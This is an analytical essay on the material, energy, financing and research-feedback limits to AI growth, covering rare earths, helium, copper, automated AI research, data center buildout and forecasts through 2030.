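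In April 2025 China began to require licenses to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures. A magnet shortage forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week that May. In October China announced much broader controls, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October controls a month later, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now ends on January 10, 2027. According to Global Rift, the April licensing rules still apply. The Pentagon responded in July 2025 by buying a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteeing it a minimum price. That protects the company if China lowers its prices, but new refineries will take years to replace Chinese supply.

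Helium had the largest supply disruption of 2026. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers, and producers get it mainly as a by-product of natural gas. The Iran war has cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck gas facilities in Qatar, and that Russia restricted its helium exports in April. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026).

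Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Buyers found another supplier within months, and by July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). TSMC was still bringing forward new fabs in October, which suggests it didn't expect a helium shortage to stop them. Europe's supply was less secure, and *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) describes Europe as scrambling for its share. The United States had finished selling its helium reserve in 2024.

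A single storm can cause a shortage of high-purity quartz. Chip companies grow silicon crystals in quartz crucibles, and most of the quartz pure enough for these comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production there in September 2024. The mines restarted within weeks, and stocks of quartz and crucibles helped chipmakers keep working, but a year-long closure would have been much harder to cover.

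### Which limit comes first

Over the next few years, control of refining and of a few sole suppliers matters most. A government can stop exports of gallium or dysprosium in a day, while building a new refinery takes years. These materials cost so little that chipmakers and equipment makers could pay many times the normal price, but paying more doesn't help if the main supplier refuses to sell.

The long time it takes to open copper mines would limit the growth of AI chips, data centers and power only later, because data centers and their power supply still use just 4 percent or so of the world's copper. If, for example, other buyers replaced a third of their copper with aluminum and other materials, that would free about 9 million tons a year, enough for data center construction to grow ninefold without new mines. If construction doubled every two years, that growth would take more than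 six years, long enough to expand existing mines and finish many projects that already have permits.

A fully automated economy would reach this limit much sooner. Binder estimates that its first doubling would take four to five years. If the copper in use doubled as well, miners would have to produce about 450 million tons in that time, four to five times today's rate. The actual need would be lower, since much of today's copper is in houses and cars that such an economy needn't duplicate. But Binder assumes that new equipment comes into use within about half a year, while mines now take more than two years to build even after they have permits.

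The amount of copper in the ground matters only after the whole economy has doubled several times. A fivefold expansion, a little over two doublings, would roughly double the equipment needed to mine each ton of copper. After a tenfold expansion, miners would be working ore close to the grade at which ordinary methods fail, and most new wiring would probably have to be aluminum.

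## Whether automated research can loosen the physical limits

Research could loosen the physical limits on AI in two ways. Better software gets more capability out of existing chips, and better designs let companies build plants and data centers that need less of the inputs whose supply grows slowly, such as copper. If AI takes over more of this research, both kinds of improvement could come much faster than they have so far.

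### More from the same chips

Researchers track software progress with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model of a given ability takes less computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. The estimates it collects for AI more generally range from a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year, and the paper uses 3.

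Even if efficiency only tripled each year, it would improve quickly compared with the pace of construction. A new American fab takes about 38 months to get from permits to production. In that time, annual tripling would let existing chips do about 32 times as much training, with no new construction.

AI already produces some of these gains. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing worldwide. For a hypothetical company with 5 gigawatts of data centers, recovering the same percentage would be equivalent to gaining 35 megawatts.

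Software gains also multiply whatever the factories deliver. Suppose the number of ASML's EUV machines grows by 23 percent a year, better chip designs get 30 percent more computing out of each wafer, and algorithms triple in efficiency. The training that labs can do then grows by a factor of

1.23 × 1.3 × 3 ≈ 4.8

a year, although the scarcest machine grows by less than a quarter. This is a good reason to expect AI to keep improving for some years even if slow inputs hold back construction. But better algorithms don't directly increase the number of chips or gigawatts.

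Some software gains also run out. If a program runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, for example, engineers can at most double the program's speed.

### Designing around slow inputs

Better physical designs help the production loop more directly. If each year miners supplied 3 percent more copper and engineers cut the copper needed per unit of computing by 20 percent, computing could grow by about 29 percent a year (1.03/0.8) without using a larger share of the copper supply. Growth would drop back to 3 percent once engineers could not reduce copper use any further.

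Some redesigns avoid the need for an approval rather than save a material. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Better methods for splitting training between sites would let a company use ten 100-megawatt sites that already have power, rather than wait years for a gigawatt in one place. Quieter cooling that uses less water would remove some of the neighbors' objections to a data center, although they could still vote against it.

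AI can speed up the design of new equipment much more than the testing and production that follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a new type of power transformer takes six months to design, a year to test and two years to put into production. If AI did the design instantly, the process would take three years instead of three and a half. Simulations could replace some of the tests, but utilities would probably want to see the new transformer work reliably before they ordered many.

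Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. An AI can find out within minutes whether a new program runs faster, but an engineer may wait months to learn whether a transformer overheats. Software research could therefore speed up well before the engineering that would save copper or electricians' time.

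### When research speeds itself up

How far automated research can go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues work this out using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress through two feedback loops. One is direct, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other goes through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with research. To find the total strength, they multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps speeding up if

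*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1.

Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of efficiency on each year's improvement, *e*₂ is the effect of efficiency on the models' capability, and *e*₃ is the effect of capability on each year's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration.

For example, let *e*₁ be 0.4, *e*₂ 0.5 and *e*₃ 0.8. The sum is

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement grows only by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent. If models became twice as useful for research, *e*₃ would be 1.6 and the sum 1.2. The growth rate would then rise by 15 percent with each doubling of efficiency.

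### The 15 percent threshold

To apply the condition to real models, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort eventually brings about 1 percent more efficiency. That adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least another 1 percent, so a whole point has to raise it by at least

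1/0.065 ≈ 15 percent.

One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The observed productivity gain is about 9 percent per point, or about fourfold over 16 points. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive.

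Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Both the 9 percent and the 15 percent figures could be far off. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the engineers' answers would already exceed. If research effort has grown faster since coding agents arrived, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. The gain per point also seems to be rising. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started.

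### Adding chips and money

The 15 percent threshold assumes a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe economic loops, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing and data. To include these loops, they divide the strength of the loop through AI by 1 − *e*₁, add the strengths of the economic loops, and again check whether the total exceeds 1.

In the first example above, the loop through AI becomes 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Suppose that 1 percent more capability brings in 0.5 percent more revenue, and 1 percent more computing for training raises capability by 0.5 percent. This loop through revenue and training adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another loop, through computing for research, adds 0.17, the total is 1.09. Because the total is above 1, progress speeds up, though it would have slowed down with a fixed number of chips.

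Slow inputs can reverse this result. The calculation assumes that the amount of computing purchased rises in proportion to revenue. But if the supply elasticity of computing is 1, buyers must pay twice the price per unit to get twice as much, so 1 percent more spending buys only 0.5 percent more computing. Both economic loops are then half as strong, and the total falls to 0.88.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links software research to research in other sectors, such as hardware. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

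Fields that would each slow down alone can speed up if progress in each helps the other. Suppose software and hardware research have feedback strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, and 1 percent more progress in either raises the yearly improvement in the other by 0.3 percent. Their combined strength is then about 1.05, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects. Binder's growth rate also comes from an eigenvalue.

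Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the research in other sectors, output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The result shows how much a little automation of hardware research could add, but it isn't a forecast of what factories could build in six years.

Models of this kind usually treat feedback as continuous, although building things takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. A software loop can take only months. If a hardware loop took three years and each round made chips ten times better, chips would be a hundred times better after six years, but each new fab would still take three years to complete.

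A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek finds that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone, so better robots may matter more than better algorithms for the physical loop.

### Research needs computing too

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher gets far less computing for experiments.

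In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. How much these AI researchers could achieve depends on how well their work can substitute for experiments.

Suppose research spending is initially split equally between labor and experiments, and AI then multiplies the labor by a thousand. Research output rises more than 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.6, but less than doubles if it is 0.5.

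The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from AI labs' spending. They got about 2.6 using total research computing, but roughly zero when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but that they can already make some predictions from very small experiments and might get better at it.

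New algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training computing. In that case, a lab with 10 units of computing would gain nothing from raising the quality of its algorithms from 10 to 1,000 until it had more chips. There is evidence that past progress helped large models more than small ones, but this may be because labs expected to keep adding chips and looked for improvements suited to larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different improvements.

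Estimates that leave out such limits are more optimistic. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Whitfill that puts the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9, where a return above 1 means fully automated research keeps accelerating. Without other constraints, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds a lower return of 1.07 for efficiency, and software progress takes off in 49 percent of its simulations. The model accounts for the computing needed to run AI researchers but not their experiments, so 49 percent may be too high.

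### What METR and OpenAI have measured

The best evidence on real acceleration comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI's help, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain it.

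The size of the speedup is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that a shortage of computing for experiments is already stopping progress. But Anthropic's computing was growing throughout, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

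OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures measure how well AI does parts of the research, not how fast the models improve. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" but cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

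### Fewer chips or more

In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had reportedly cost little to train. Many investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. The hyperscalers still spent more on data centers that year than in 2024.

If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same work needs a third of the chips. But the work also gets cheaper, and demand for chips rises if customers respond by using more than three times as much AI. So far the number of chips has kept growing despite the savings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the amount of AI work it can do grows about tenfold annually. Some of the growth in chips is due to investors' expectations, so it could slow if AI earns less than they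 hope.

Automated research also adds to the demand. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In July OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

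Software progress makes AI's capability less dependent on new construction for a few years, but will probably increase demand for construction. When a data center can do more valuable work, developers can justify paying more for electricians, turbines and land. If a county approves only two sites a year, better software makes each one more valuable and gives developers more reason to look for a third site elsewhere.

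## What the buildout up to late 2026 shows

The construction boom that began in 2023 is a partial test of the three views. If slow inputs limit the growth of the production loop, that growth should have slowed as shortages appeared. If they only raise its cost, growth should have continued while each unit of computing became harder to pay for. If the loop was starting to supply itself, each new gigawatt should have required fewer workers and less outside money.

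### Growth in computing, power and spending

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it doubles about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Total capacity grew an average of 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives only 2.6-fold for the latest year. Much of the difference comes from the 2023 surge, which raised the average.

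Chip sales may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

Chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year, so when computing grows 2.5-fold in a year, power has to grow only about 1.8-fold (2.5/1.4). Gartner (2026) forecasts that power demand from all data centers will rise 27 percent in 2026, from 104 to 132 gigawatts. The two rates are compatible because AI accounts for only part of that demand. AI needed 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so 80 percent growth would add 24 gigawatts, most of the 28-gigawatt increase that Gartner forecasts.

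Capital spending has sped up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings. The last column of the table estimates how much more computing a dollar bought than the year before, by dividing 2.5-fold growth in chip sales by the growth in spending.

| Year | Capital spending | Change in spending | Gain in computing per dollar |
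|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | – |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 66% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 48% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% | 26% |

If shortages were making the loop more expensive, the gain would shrink as it has, but this evidence is only suggestive. The spending includes Amazon's warehouses, and companies pay for land and buildings long before the chips arrive, so some of the 2026 spending is for computing that will start up in 2027 or 2028.

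### From bare ground to a gigawatt

Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the record was the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, at Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI expected its successor, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million in July 2026. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and allowing for errors in the estimates gives growth of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

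Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. Extending the trend would give more than 5 million by then, so the record would still be somewhat behind.

A site takes between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total facility power, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 had the shortest schedule, 12 months, which would have ended in February 2026. But in April it had only half the computing that Epoch AI expected in July, so it probably took about 16 months. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2's servers and other IT equipment at 946 megawatts, second to Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037.

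Google's campus in Fort Wayne, Indiana, appears to be the slowest of the very large sites. It had no computing capacity in September 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to pass a million H100 equivalents in April 2028, about three and a half years later.

These times leave out much of the wait for slow inputs. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that crews have begun to clear land or build, and by then the developer usually has the site and many of the approvals. A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis.

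### Projects that slipped

In the research firm Sightline Climate's *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts of data centers due worldwide in 2026, of which only about 5 were under construction. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts to be delayed past the end of the year. In spring 2026 several news outlets used this forecast to report that half of the data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation, but half was the top of Sightline's range, and the firm didn't say that developers had canceled any projects.

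According to Sightline, 26 percent of the capacity due in 2025 was delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition as the causes.

Even in the worst case in Sightline's forecast, with half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 delayed, developers would build more capacity than in 2025. Latitude Media reports that 16 gigawatts is nearly triple what developers built in 2025, which implies a little under 6 gigawatts that year. The remaining 8 gigawatts would be about 40 percent more than that.

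SemiAnalysis thinks the forecast is far too pessimistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that over six months their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. They also count more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and their stability doesn't prove that the data centers will be finished. But its main criticism is persuasive. Sightline's total includes projects that developers had announced for 2026 without starting work, and many of those were never going to open on time.

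The delays that SemiAnalysis accepts as real have varied causes. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. It took 10 or 11 months because equipment came late and the cooling took longer to install than the shell took to build. In Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific blamed its delay on permits, weather and a redesign to fit Nvidia's newer chips.

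Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico has had the longest delay. It was originally due to start operating in late 2026, powered by gas turbines on site. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing on the turbines' air permits, and Oracle switched to fuel cells. The fuel cells need a new gas pipeline, but the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators then began a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, although Epoch AI still projected in November that the campus would be complete in 2028. Oracle could spend more to replace the turbines, but it still needed approval for the pipeline.

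Some plans fail for financial reasons. OpenAI and Oracle had discussed expanding their Abilene site from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, but dropped the plan because of financing disputes and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own demand, according to Sightline's newsletter Powerstack. Epoch AI's data from June list Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion there, so Microsoft seems to have taken the space.

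Developers are also announcing new projects more slowly. Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* cites Wood Mackenzie's count of 36 gigawatts of new American plans in the first quarter of 2026, 19 percent less than in the previous quarter. Developers have already announced 331 gigawatts, so the slowdown will matter only if most of those plans turn out to be speculative.

### A different shortage every year

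People have named a different input as the main constraint about once a year. In 2023 it was chip packaging, which was still tight in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. During 2025 people turned their attention to electricity. Memory prices jumped at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components had already risen from 52 to 63 percent in two years. In June Gartner named power as the constraint on AI capacity. By July investors were worrying about money, and in October TSMC expected the shortage of advanced chips to get worse in 2027.

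Sales growth didn't clearly slow when any of these changes happened after 2024. The large drop, from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, came as the first rush of orders ended. The packaging shortage may have contributed, but it already existed in 2023, when sales grew fastest.

This is good evidence that no single input has capped growth so far. Suppliers expanded or buyers worked around the shortage, and then the next input became scarce. This pattern fits the view that slow inputs raise costs and cause delays better than the view that they stop growth. But nobody knows how fast computing would have grown with plentiful packaging, power and memory. Growth of 2.5-fold a year could be well below what customers would have paid for.

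### Spending more than operations bring in

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centers out of their operating cash flow. But their capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by about 23 percent. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so in the second quarter.

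According to Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed the line by June, Amazon was crossing it, and Microsoft would not cross it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

All five companies remain profitable, and they can borrow, sell shares or lease data centers from others. FactSet (2026) describes them as doing more of all three. But a year after spending caught up with operating cash flow, it would be 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, times as large, and outsiders would have to supply 28 percent of it. After two years, they would have to supply 48 percent.

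Investors' willingness to do this depends on the profits they expect. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment expected through 2027. If investors refused and spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, the loop would slow but not stop. Spending growth of 23 percent, combined with the 26 percent gain in computing per dollar estimated for 2026, would still increase the computing power of chips sold each year by about 55 percent, compared with 150 percent now.

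Investors became more doubtful about AI in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes investors as worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. According to 24/7 Wall St., chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

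Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but they affect construction slowly because companies have already paid for much of what will open in 2027. An August analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The autumn falls in share prices weaken that conclusion somewhat, and financing is now a plausible limit for 2028, especially for companies such as Oracle that already spend more than their operations bring in.

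### Room that later doublings may not have

AI has grown this fast partly because it started small and could draw on spare grid capacity and on other industries' workers and chips. Some of that spare supply is now used up. In 2025 four AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, so AI can get much more of these only if total supply grows. They used only about 12 percent of advanced chip production, so their share of it could still double about three times.

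OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the world's total computing does.

Spending faces a similar limit. Wachter and Wachter compare the five companies' spending with all private fixed investment in the United States, which covers houses, factories, equipment and software. The ratio was 3.3 percent in 2022 and will be about 14 percent in 2026. Two more doublings would bring it to 55 percent, and a third would push the spending above everything that American companies and households now invest. Some of the spending is abroad and the economy will grow, but the second or third of these doublings would still be much harder than the two since 2022.

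A few years of rapid growth are therefore weak evidence about the long run, because a loop can grow tenfold before it slows drastically, as in the earlier example. There is even less evidence that the loop of AI chips, data centers and power can supply itself. People still do most of the work of building data centers, and Stanford's measure for the electronics industry shows no shift away from labor.

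### The International Energy Agency's projection to 2030

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects much slower growth in power use. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

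Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that, according to the International Energy Agency, the buildout is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data center capacity than the local grids can now support, and the agency doesn't expect them to build all of it.

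Doubling in five years means growing about 15 percent a year, while Gartner forecasts 26 percent for 2026 alone. Three quarters of the extra 500 terawatt-hours could run about 43 gigawatts of AI data centers around the clock. Added to the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, that means AI power would grow about 20 percent a year. If chips kept getting 40 percent more efficient each year, installed computing could still grow nearly 70 percent a year, less than half the recent rate.

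Gartner is more optimistic and expects data centers of all kinds to need 290 gigawatts in 2030. But if AI's power needs kept growing by 80 percent a year, AI alone would need more than 560 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Both forecasts imply that this growth will slow sharply before then.
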